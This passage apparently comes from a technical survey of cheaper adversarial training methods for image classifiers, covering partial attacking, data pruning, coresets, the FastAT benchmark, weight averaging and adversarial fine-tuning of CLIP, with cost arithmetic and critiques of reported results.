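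In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) present C²R, a distillation method that concentrates on the images closest to being mislabelled under attack. It reuses each image's previous perturbation while that still works, which made distillation 1.4 times faster than with multi-step PGD. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 13.4% with one image per class but only 3.6% with 50. D⁴M, a distillation method that doesn't aim at robustness, reached 3.5% with 50 and had higher clean accuracy.

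These figures are very low for CIFAR-10. A program that gives every image the same label has 10% accuracy under any attack, and the small network that Tsilivis and colleagues trained adversarially had 26.2% at twice the bound.

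## Attacking or training on only part of the data

Most of the methods described so far attack every image and try to reduce the computation each attack takes. Another approach is to attack fewer images. Selective attacking trains on all the images but attacks only some of them, while data pruning trains only on the images it attacks and leaves out the rest. For the same number of attacked images, pruning saves more because it also reduces the computation needed for weight updates.

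### The cost of a partial attack

If a program attacks a fraction ρ of each batch, the attack takes 2KρF instead of 2KF. The weight update still takes 3F, because it runs on the whole batch. Relative to full PGD-K training, the cost is

$$\frac{3+2K\rho}{3+2K}$$

With K = 10 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 13/23, or 57%, so attacking half of the images makes training 1.8 times as fast rather than twice as fast. The speedup falls further short of 1/ρ as ρ shrinks, and training without any attacks would be only 7.7 times as fast. The savings are smaller with single-step attacks, where attacking half of the images cuts the arithmetic by only a fifth.

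Choosing the images also takes computation. Ranking a batch by the network's outputs takes one forward pass, F, unless the program can reuse a pass it needs anyway. Ranking by each image's weight gradient takes at least 3F. For K = 10, the speedups are:

| Fraction attacked | 1/ρ | Random choice | Choice by outputs | Choice by weight gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
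| 0.25 | 4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |

### Attacking a fixed subset

In *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024) split the training set in two before training. In every epoch, they attacked all the images in one part and none in the other. To rank the images by difficulty, they trained an ordinary network and measured how uncertain its predictions were throughout training.

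The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 when they attacked the hardest images first, using 7-step attacks with perturbations limited to an overall size of 0.5. The arithmetic uses the formula and doesn't count the computation needed to rank the images.

| Images attacked | Arithmetic | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 26% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 10,000 | 34% | 91.2% | 59.1% |
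| 15,000 | 42% | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 25,000 | 59% | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 40,000 | 84% | 89.4% | 68.7% |
| 50,000 (all) | 100% | 89.2% | 69.0% |

Attacking a tenth of the images gave three quarters of the robust accuracy, and attacking half lost less than three points.

Ranking the images by difficulty was hardly worthwhile. It requires an ordinary training run of the same length, which adds 18 percentage points to the computation, and attacking random subsets worked about as well as attacking the hardest images at every subset size. This was also true on CIFAR-100 and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Only attacking the easiest images worked much worse. Losch and colleagues suggest that variety among the attacked images matters more than how close they are to the decision boundary.

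Attacking only part of the data works partly because robustness spreads to unattacked images. Attacking only the cats in CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy on the other nine classes from almost zero to 37.8%, and attacking only the cars raised it to 17.1%. But the effect shrinks as the perturbations grow. When the perturbation bound was doubled to 1.0, attacking the cats added only 12 points on the other classes, so partial attacks may lose more robustness at large bounds.

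### Choosing images within each batch

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, choose a new quarter of each batch to attack with ten PGD steps. They tested two selection rules:

- The margin rule favours images near the decision boundary. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, and an image's chance of selection is inversely proportional to the size of its margin.
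- The gradient-matching rule favours images whose weight gradient points in the same direction as the batch average.

The choice is random for the first two epochs, when the network's scores are still unreliable. The training loss combines the loss on the attacked quarter with the clean loss on the whole batch. Robust accuracy in the table is under a 40-step attack:

| Images attacked | MNIST clean | MNIST robust | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust |
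|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.8% | 91.1% | 78.7% | 38.0% |
| Random quarter | 97.4% | 89.0% | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| Quarter, by margin | 98.1% | 91.3% | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| Quarter, by gradient | 98.3% | 90.8% | 73.5% | 32.2% |

Ye and colleagues say their method reduces computation by a factor of about 1/ρ, which would be four, and describe the CIFAR-10 run as nearly twice as fast. Their times of 255.6 and 198.5 minutes give a factor of only 1.29. Measured in F, a batch takes 5F for the attack, 3F for the clean loss and 0.75F for the adversarial loss, so an efficient program could have been 2.6 times faster. The robustness results also need stronger tests, because an ordinary network kept 11.6% accuracy under their attack on CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks usually fall to about zero.

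Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, could not reproduce the advantage of the margin rule. When they attacked a fifth of each CIFAR-10 batch, choosing images by margin and choosing them at random both gave 31.9% accuracy under a 50-step attack. The margin rule took 99.9 minutes, compared with 18.7 minutes for attacking every image. Inefficient code probably caused the slowdown, since computing margins needs only a forward pass. They also tested a method that attacks every image and then trains on those with the highest loss, which saves no attack steps and took 24 minutes.

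The AGAT method randomly alters a copy of each image, for instance by flipping or shifting it, and divides the change in the network's scores by the change in the pixels. It then attacks only the images with the largest ratios. Attacking a fifth of CIFAR-10 this way gave 38.5% robust accuracy, compared with 36.1% for full PGD training.

Short training may explain why attacking fewer images appeared to make the network more robust, which would be a surprising effect. Teymourian and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD-10 and reached 46.2% accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack. The timings are also hard to interpret. AGAT took 86% as long as full PGD training on CIFAR-10 but only 44% as long on CIFAR-100. Full PGD training took twice as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, even though the datasets have the same number of images of the same size, so those two runs must have differed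 in some other way.

A simpler approach is to run a weak attack on the whole training set and use adversarial training only for the images that are vulnerable to it. *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) reports that this made training 2 to 3.5 times faster with comparable robustness.

### Adversarial coresets

A coreset is a small, weighted subset that can stand in for a whole dataset. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, brought the idea to adversarial training. They look for a subset S of the training set V, with weights γ, that gives nearly the same gradient as the full adversarial loss:

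$$\min_{S,\,\gamma}\;\Big\|\sum_{i\in V}\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\,x_j+\delta_j,\,y_j)\Big\|$$

If the two sums were equal, an update on the subset would change the network exactly as an update on all the data would.

The adversarial loss is a maximum over perturbations, and the worst perturbation shifts when the weights change. At the maximum, a small change in the perturbation can't raise the loss to first order, so the gradient can be computed at the attacked image as usual, without accounting for this shift. This follows from Danskin's theorem, which, as in PGD training, holds only approximately for real networks.

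Training then goes as follows:

1. Train on all the data for the first few epochs.
2. Attack every training image and compute the loss gradient for the last layer only, which takes about as much computation as a forward pass.
3. Use a greedy algorithm to pick whole batches and their weights, since finding the best subset exactly is computationally intractable.
4. Run weighted adversarial training on the subset for T epochs, then return to step 2.

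Each selection takes about (2K + 1)F per batch of the full dataset. After the warm-up, training on half of the data with K = 10 and a new selection every 20 epochs takes about 55% of the compute of full training, including the selections.

The follow-up, *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2022), tests larger networks and adds a convergence proof. For a convex loss, the distance from the optimum is at most the sum of a term that shrinks with more epochs and a term proportional to the average gradient error. Neural networks' losses aren't convex, so the proof motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

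Unlike single-step methods, coresets work with any attack. They can be used, for example, with perceptual adversarial training, which limits how much an attack changes a network's internal features for an image rather than how much it changes each pixel. The table compares training on all the data with training on a coreset. For perceptual training, robust accuracy is averaged over five kinds of attack not used in training.

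| Training | Network and data | Share kept | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 293 → 148 | 83.1% → 80.7% | 41.4% → 45.2% |
| PGD | Wide network, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 2,713 → 1,364 | 86.3% → 83.5% | 45.5% → 42.2% |
| PGD | ResNet-34, ImageNet-100 | 50% | 855 → 404 | 67.1% → 65.2% | 40.5% → 40.7% |
| PGD | ResNet-18, SVHN (house numbers) | 30% | 389 → 126 | 95.3% → 95.6% | 53.0% → 50.4% |
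| TRADES | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 344 → 179 | 85.4% → 83.1% | 44.2% → 41.5% |
| TRADES | ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 50% | 2,366 → 1,360 | 59.9% → 56.5% | 23.7% → 21.9% |
| Perceptual | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 40% | 1,683 → 787 | 86.0% → 83.1% | 48.0% → 46.1% |
| Perceptual | ResNet-50, 12 ImageNet classes | 50% | 5,613 → 2,866 | 91.2% → 87.1% | 53.2% → 53.2% |

Training on all the data for fewer epochs can work better than training on a coreset. When Dolatabadi and colleagues halved the number of epochs for the wide network on CIFAR-10, training on all the data took 1,024 minutes and reached 86.8% clean and 48.9% robust accuracy. The coreset run with the long schedule took more time and had lower clean and robust accuracy. Using a coreset with the short schedule cut the time to 523 minutes, with the same robust accuracy but 2.5 points lower clean accuracy. Dolatabadi and colleagues did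 not compare this with training on all the data for a quarter of the original epochs, which would take about as long.

It is also unclear how much compute selection takes. By the count above, choosing a new coreset after every epoch should take longer than full training, because each selection requires attacking all the data. The reported time was only 576 minutes, so selection probably used an attack that needs much less compute than the one used in training.

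One experiment on ResNet-18 compared pruning with selective attacking by putting the images outside the coreset back into training without attacking them. Clean accuracy rose from 80.7% to 84.3%, but robust accuracy fell from 45.2% to 40.1%, probably because half of the loss now came from clean images. Training took only five minutes longer.

### Pruning and random subsets

Pruning did worse in tests with AutoAttack. In *Less is More*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 with the TRADES loss on 30% of CIFAR-10 or 50% of CIFAR-100, choosing a new subset every 20 epochs. One of their two methods matches gradients as Dolatabadi's group did, and the other picks the subset that should give the lowest loss on attacked validation images. They compared both with Bullet-Train, which keeps all the images but varies the attack computation according to how each image responds to an attack.

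| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | Speedup | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 82.7% | 49.1% | – | 55.9% | 23.4% | – |
| Bullet-Train | 84.6% | 47.9% | 2.2 | 59.4% | 23.9% | 2.2 |
| Pruned, by gradient | 75.7% | 42.2% | 3.0 | 51.0% | 20.4% | 1.9 |
| Pruned, by validation loss | 77.6% | 41.6% | 3.4 | 51.3% | 20.6% | 1.9 |

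On CIFAR-100, Bullet-Train was both faster and more accurate than pruning. On CIFAR-10, pruning was faster but cost about seven points of robust accuracy.

Evidence on whether careful selection beats random pruning is mixed. In both papers by Dolatabadi's group, coresets gave lower robust error than random subsets of the same size. Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, found the opposite for selection by loss. They used single-step training with a random start and dropped part of CIFAR-10 once, early in training. The loss-based rule dropped equal numbers of the images with the highest and the lowest loss. The figures are averages over 30 runs:

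| Images dropped | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 44.6% | 30.2 |
| 20%, random | 73.3% | 39.6% | 25.6 |
| 20%, by loss | 70.7% | 37.8% | 26.4 |
| 60%, random | 64.0% | 33.5% | 16.0 |
| 60%, by loss | 50.6% | 25.3% | 16.6 |

Dropping only low-loss images did the most damage, while dropping only high-loss images was just slightly worse than dropping images at random. High-loss images include mislabelled and unusual ones, which may teach the network little about robustness. This is consistent with Losch and colleagues' finding that easy images were the least useful to attack, because their experiments kept those images in training in clean form instead of dropping them.

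*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also finds that hard images can reduce robustness. In one experiment, adversarial training started with 5,000 hard and 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images, and dropping the hard ones halfway through improved robustness. Hard images are much rarer in the full dataset, so dropping them there may help less.

### Does robustness need more data?

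The main objection to pruning is that robustness requires more training data than ordinary accuracy does. In 2018 Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple problem with two classes of points scattered around opposite centres in d dimensions. A single training example can be enough for low ordinary error, but the number needed for low error under attack grows roughly with √d. With few examples, every learned weight is slightly wrong. These errors mostly cancel out on a clean input, but an attacker can shift each coordinate so that the errors add up.

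Robust accuracy also fell more than clean accuracy in the pruning experiments. When Kaufmann's group dropped 60% of CIFAR-10 at random, the network lost a fifth of its clean accuracy and a quarter of its robust accuracy. In the TRADES experiment, which used gradient-based pruning to keep 30% of the data, the losses were 9% and 14%. This is only indirect evidence of how adversarial and ordinary training compare, because both accuracies come from adversarially trained networks, and ordinary training might lose more or less clean accuracy on the same subsets.

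Pruned runs also make fewer weight updates, which could explain part of the drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this by doubling the training to 200 epochs. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 42.2% to 43.6%, still more than five points below the 100-epoch run on all the data. The speedup over that run also shrank to about 1.4 times. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from the missing images.

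Training on a coreset sometimes raised robust accuracy, but this is weak evidence against the objection because halving the epochs on the full dataset raised it too. This suggests that the long runs had overfitted and that less training of any kind would have helped. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks are trained on far more than the original 50,000 images, including millions of synthetic ones.

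## A controlled comparison of the cheap methods

Most of the comparisons so far mix differences in method with differences in network, schedule or code. The FastAT Benchmark of Pan and Yao removes many of these other differences by running 21 variants of adversarial training with one codebase and one recipe. On CIFAR-10, a single-step method called LIET came within half a point of the best PGD network's accuracy under AutoAttack and took 37% of the time to train. But much of the apparent gap between methods comes from weight averaging, which can be added to training regardless of the attack used.

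### One recipe for every method

Every run lasts 100 epochs, with batches of 128 images and the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The network is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreAct ResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet. Pan and Yao train every method three times from different random seeds, without extra or synthetic images. They hold back 1,000 or 2,000 training images and run the final tests on the version from each run that does best on these images under a 10-step PGD attack. Pan (2026) gives the perturbation bound as 8/255 in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, a follow-up that reuses the results.

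These are some of the results on CIFAR-10, with the standard deviation over the three runs:

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Seconds | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 | 1.39 |
| PGD, no weight averaging | 85.4% | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 6,954 | 1.30 |
| Free training | 75.2% | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 1,979 | 1.40 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 1.39 |
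| FGSM-RS-CS | 80.5% | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 | 1.95 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 1.40 |

FGSM-RS-CS was the fastest of the 21 variants on this dataset and was over 5 points more robust than plain random-start training. Results from random-start training varied widely between runs, so a single run is a poor predictor of the next.

ELLE, the method that penalises curvature, varied even more. It averaged 32.5%, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which would fit two runs near 47% and one near 3%. Under a 50-step PGD attack the standard deviation was only 8.8 points, so the bad run must still have looked fairly robust to PGD. Choosing the final version by PGD accuracy therefore doesn't reliably screen out such networks.

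### How LIET and FGSM-RS-CS work

LIET targets label leaking, in which the network identifies the correct label from a single-step perturbation. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, found that after a collapse, some of this label information transfers from one image to another. LIET captures it by attacking a plain grey image once for each class, producing a pattern for each. Before attacking a training image, LIET randomly adds or subtracts the pattern for that image's class, then computes the FGSM step from the result. It applies only the step, without the pattern, to the original image.

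The grey image takes almost no computation, because the program refreshes the patterns only every ten or twenty batches. LIET also penalises differences between the network's predictions on the clean and attacked images, which needs an extra forward pass on the clean batch. LIET was 37% slower than random-start training on CIFAR-10.

FGSM-RS-CS adds a constraint called ConvergeSmooth to the random start. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence*, noticed that the loss jumps abnormally when a network collapses, so they penalise jumps. Let u be the average clean loss in the previous epoch. If the clean loss on the current batch differs from u by more than a threshold γ, the training loss becomes

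$$L_{\text{adv}} + w\,\mathrm{sign}(L_{\text{clean}}-u)\,L_{\text{clean}}$$

where w is usually 1. If the clean loss has dropped too far, the sign is negative and the extra term pushes it back up. The threshold follows the change between the previous two epochs, within fixed limits.

Penalizing a network for doing well on clean images makes sense because a sudden improvement there is a symptom of collapse. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches during FGSM training. Between two of these checkpoints, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% while accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

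The constraint also needs a forward pass on the clean batch. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, runs took 75 minutes with the constraint and 67 without it. In the benchmark's CIFAR-10 tests, the constrained version finished 4% sooner despite the extra computation, so differences of a few per cent in these times mean little. On Tiny-ImageNet, the constrained version took 23% longer.

### Weight averaging as a confounder

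Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the weights, which follows the trained weights slowly:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\,\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The program recalculates the average after every update. With the benchmark's τ of 0.9995, the average mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10. The attack and the gradients still use θ, and the averaged copy is used only for testing. On CIFAR-10, averaging added about 1% to the time of PGD training and less than 0.1 GB to memory use.

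It raised PGD's accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 3.3 points. Changing the attack usually mattered less. Twelve of the 18 single-step methods ended between 47.4% and 50.1% on CIFAR-10, although they span several years of new starting points and penalties.

Six points is a surprisingly large gain from averaging, though. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* found that averaging adds about 1.1 points without extra data, similar to the gain from the TRADES loss. Jia and colleagues had measured 48.7% for PGD training on CIFAR-10, well above the benchmark's 44.3%. Something besides the lack of averaging may therefore have lowered the results of the unaveraged PGD runs.

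Pan and Yao state that they applied averaging and label smoothing (training towards slightly uncertain labels) to every method, and that neither gives any method an advantage. But they list PGD both with and without averaging, and only the averaged version can be compared fairly with the other methods. Averaging also seems to help some methods more than others. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) reports that simply adding it to random-start training didn't improve robustness.

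Averaging can also hide catastrophic overfitting. In the collapse that Pan tracked, the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD while the trained weights lost most of theirs. Pan found eleven CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark in which the trained weights collapsed. The averaged weights never collapsed in seven of these runs, and in the other four they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later. Together with choosing the best epoch, this explains how plain FGSM training could score 37.3% in the benchmark when it ended at 0.0% in Park and Lee's tests. Averaging gave less protection on CIFAR-100, where the averaged weights collapsed in all nine runs that Pan could check, sometimes only one epoch after the trained weights.

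Weight averaging also does not stop the slower overfitting seen in long PGD runs. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that the averaged weights, too, lose robust accuracy as training continues after the learning rate drops.

### Do single-step methods match PGD?

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass the robustness of PGD training. This clearly holds when PGD is used without averaging, since 14 of the 18 single-step methods did better on CIFAR-10. Whether it holds when PGD is used with averaging depends on the dataset. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, followed by time and memory on Tiny-ImageNet. NuAT is a single-step method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images across a whole batch.

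| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 28,573 | 4.56 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 11,463 | 4.61 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 11,200 | 18.57 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 15,309 | 6.58 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% | 10,000 | 6.64 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 8,163 | 4.56 |
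| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 35,944 | 6.76 |
| Random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 8,129 | 4.56 |
| Free training | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% | 8,293 | 4.57 |

On CIFAR-10, no single-step method matched PGD's robust accuracy. NuAT came closest, at 0.39 points behind, a small gap but more than twice the standard deviation of either method. On CIFAR-100, LIET was 0.26 points behind and had lower clean accuracy (50.5% against 57.6%). On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET was 0.11 points ahead, which is less than PGD's variation between seeds, and its clean accuracy was again lower (44.8% against 48.1%). It would be fair to say that the single-step methods nearly match PGD, but the claim that they surpass it rests on LIET's small lead on Tiny-ImageNet.

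The ranking also depends on the attack used for testing. Under 50-step PGD, the single-step method LIET beat averaged PGD training on all three datasets, by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10.

A method chosen for its CIFAR-10 results can do badly on other datasets. NuAT had the best single-step result on CIFAR-10, but the worst of all on CIFAR-100 and one of the worst on Tiny-ImageNet. The cause may be its settings rather than the method itself. When Pan used NuAT's penalty in a new method, the penalty strength used for CIFAR-10, 4.0, led to 11.2% on CIFAR-100, and a strength of about 1 fixed this. Pan and Yao kept a separate settings file for each method but don't explain how they chose the values, so a low score could be due to a poor method or a poor setting. They also helped to develop LIET and FGSM-UAP, so they probably knew how to tune those two better than the rest.

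A new method that Pan built on the same recipe strengthened the case for "surpass" in November 2026. It combines NuAT's penalty with a second penalty on the difference between each image's clean and attacked outputs. If accuracy under PGD on the held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the weights with their running average. The method reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. A CIFAR-10 run took 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for averaged PGD.

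That equals PGD on CIFAR-10 and beats it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the CIFAR-100 lead depends on the strength of NuAT's penalty. Lowering it from 1.25 to 1.0 reduced accuracy to 26.57%, below PGD. Pan tuned the strength on each dataset but took the PGD figures unchanged from the benchmark. The 0.7-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet is more convincing. Resetting the weights did not contribute to either lead, because accuracy never fell far enough to trigger it in the final runs on those datasets. It did matter on CIFAR-10, where two of four runs collapsed without it and none of four collapsed with it. As Pan points out, four runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

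### Time and memory on larger images

Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images, twice as many as CIFAR-10, and each image has four times as many pixels (64×64). This is still a small dataset, but it is large enough that some methods no longer take little compute.

On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, 26% longer than PGD, and was almost 2 points less robust, so there is no reason to choose it over PGD there. It took 4.4 times as long as plain FGSM training, compared with 2.8 times on CIFAR-10, which is close to the factor of three that de Jorge and colleagues reported. Pan and Yao attribute the long time to the higher resolution, but a simple count of passes wouldn't predict a higher ratio, because higher resolution slows every pass by about the same factor.

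The problem with FGSM-PGI is the memory its stored perturbations take up. One set for Tiny-ImageNet needs 4.9 GB at 32 bits per number. The network itself trains in under 5 GB, but FGSM-PGI used 14 GB more than PGD, enough for nearly three such sets, so it does not fit on a 16 GB graphics processor. FGSM-UAP, which shares its starting perturbations between images, used 4.58 GB and lost only 0.65 points of robust accuracy.

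N-FGSM looks better here than on CIFAR-10. Without a penalty term, it came within a point of averaged PGD and took 29% as long. Methods that add a penalty scored at most 1.1 points higher than N-FGSM and took at least a third longer.

### Equal epochs and unequal compute

All methods get 100 epochs, but an epoch of PGD takes about 3.7 times as long as an epoch of single-step training with a random start. The benchmark therefore compares robustness after equal numbers of epochs, while someone with a fixed budget needs to know what each method can do in equal time. In the 2,605 seconds that LIET took on CIFAR-10, PGD could train for 37 epochs. The benchmark doesn't include that comparison, although Wong and colleagues had already reached 45% robust accuracy with only ten epochs of PGD. It also omits PGD with two or three steps, which would fill much of the gap in training time between single-step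 methods and full PGD.

A shared schedule can also suit some methods better than others. All runs use a learning rate of 0.1, but Wong and colleagues found that free training failed above 0.04 on their schedule. That might explain why free training's clean accuracy was 10 points lower than PGD's here, while the two were almost equal in the original experiments by Shafahi and colleagues.

The benchmark's results may not hold at larger perturbation bounds. Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, twice the benchmark's bound of 8/255. PGD training took 370 minutes and reached 26.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. Random-start training ended at 0.0% without the ConvergeSmooth constraint and reached 19.4% with it, in 75 minutes. Adding ConvergeSmooth to FGSM-MEP, which uses stored perturbations, gave 23.7% in 101 minutes. The random start with ConvergeSmooth was about 7 points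 behind PGD, compared with less than 2 points behind averaged PGD in the benchmark.

Pan and Yao's benchmark includes no ImageNet runs and no wide networks. Random-start training failed completely on wide networks in the tests by Teymourian and colleagues. The benchmark also omits YOPO and ATTA, so the best evidence on those two methods still comes from the separate comparisons by Park and Lee and by Huang and colleagues.

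## Adversarial fine-tuning of ordinary trained models

Adversarial fine-tuning takes a network that has finished ordinary training and trains it on adversarial examples for a short final run, whereas nearly all the methods described so far use them from the first epochs. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the image-text model CLIP this way in *Robust CLIP*, using about 0.2% of the compute of its original training. At ε = 4/255, accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs rose from zero to between 33% and 44%, depending on the training loss. Accuracy on unaltered images from other datasets fell by 12 to 19 percentage points.

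### A worked example

Many features that help a network tell classes apart are also useful under attack. Ordinary training can teach them at 3F per batch, while training with ten attack steps takes 23F. The table gives the arithmetic for each batch of the training set over a whole run:

| Plan | Total | Share of full PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs of PGD-10 | 2,300F | 100% |
| 100 ordinary epochs, then 10 of PGD-10 | 300F + 230F = 530F | 23% |
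| 10 epochs of PGD-10 on a model that already exists | 230F | 10% |
| 100 epochs with a single attack step | 500F | 22% |
| 23 epochs of PGD-10 from random weights | 529F | 23% |

Fine-tuning takes 4.3 times less compute if the ordinary epochs are counted, and ten times less if someone else has already trained the model. The last two rows show the alternatives for someone without a trained model. A short PGD run from random weights is a strong alternative to fine-tuning, since Wong and colleagues reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in ten epochs. Fine-tuning is therefore much more worthwhile when a good trained model is available to download.

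### Ten epochs on image classifiers

*A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need* (Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong, 2020) fine-tuned ordinary classifiers with PGD for ten epochs. The learning rate starts low, rises smoothly for a few epochs and then falls quickly. The slow start is meant to keep the network from forgetting what it learned on clean images, and the fast decay leaves it little time to overfit.

They chose the short schedule after fine-tuning one PreAct ResNet-18 with six schedules. Each schedule halved the learning rate at regular intervals, and the runs differed only in the length of the interval. Longer intervals raised robust accuracy on the training images but lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the test images.

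| Data and bound | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, PGD | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Fine-tuning | 88.2% | 51.7% | 486 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | PGD from scratch | 62% | 20.5% | about 5,000 minutes |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fine-tuning | 68.2% | 23.3% | 486 minutes |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | PGD from scratch | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 hours |
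| ImageNet, 2/255 | Fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 hours |

Jeddi and colleagues describe the saving as eight- to tenfold. However, the 486 minutes can't include ordinary training, because they report that this alone took about 750 minutes for the same wide network on CIFAR-100. Including it raises the total to about 1,240 minutes and reduces the speedup to fourfold, close to the worked example. The CIFAR-10 comparison also mixes two architectures, and its PGD time comes from Shafahi and colleagues' experiments.

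The gains in robustness on the CIFAR datasets are probably due in large part to the schedule. Long PGD runs overfit badly, so a ten-epoch run could beat them from any reasonable starting point. Jeddi and colleagues didn't try their schedule from random weights, so their results don't show how much the ordinary training contributed.

They tested only with a 20-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack results for their networks don't seem to exist. Later experiments with other networks suggest that robustness from fine-tuning is real. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and measured 43.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 41.2% under AutoAttack.

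### TeCoA and FARE

CLIP has two networks. One turns an image x into a vector φ(x), called its embedding, and the other turns a text t into a vector ψ(t). Ordinary training on 400 million captioned images gives matching images and texts similar embeddings. To classify an image, a program embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for every class and picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to φ(x). Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it works on datasets that CLIP wasn't specifically trained on.

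TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), a method from 2022, treats these similarities as a classifier's scores and trains the image network on PGD attacks with the usual classification loss:

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x+\delta),\,\psi(t_k))}}$$

Here y is the correct class and the sum runs over all classes in the fine-tuning data, such as the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The loss does not preserve the embeddings' relation to other texts. The cosine also does not depend on the length of φ(x), so training can change it arbitrarily. This harms systems such as LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about images, because they use CLIP's embeddings without normalising their length.

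FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original image network and trains the new one to give attacked images the embeddings that φ₀ gives to clean ones:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

If this loss is small, the embeddings of clean images must also be close to the originals, since δ = 0 is one of the allowed perturbations. The change in an image's cosine similarity with any text is then at most

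$$\frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_0(x)\|_2}$$

so zero-shot classification should survive for any set of classes. The frozen copy adds one forward pass per batch, or F on top of 23F.

Schlarmann and colleagues trained ViT-L/14, a large CLIP image network, with both losses for two epochs on ImageNet, using ten PGD steps. They tested 1,000 images per dataset with the first two attacks of AutoAttack. "Other datasets" gives the average over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning:

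| Image network | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, ε = 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
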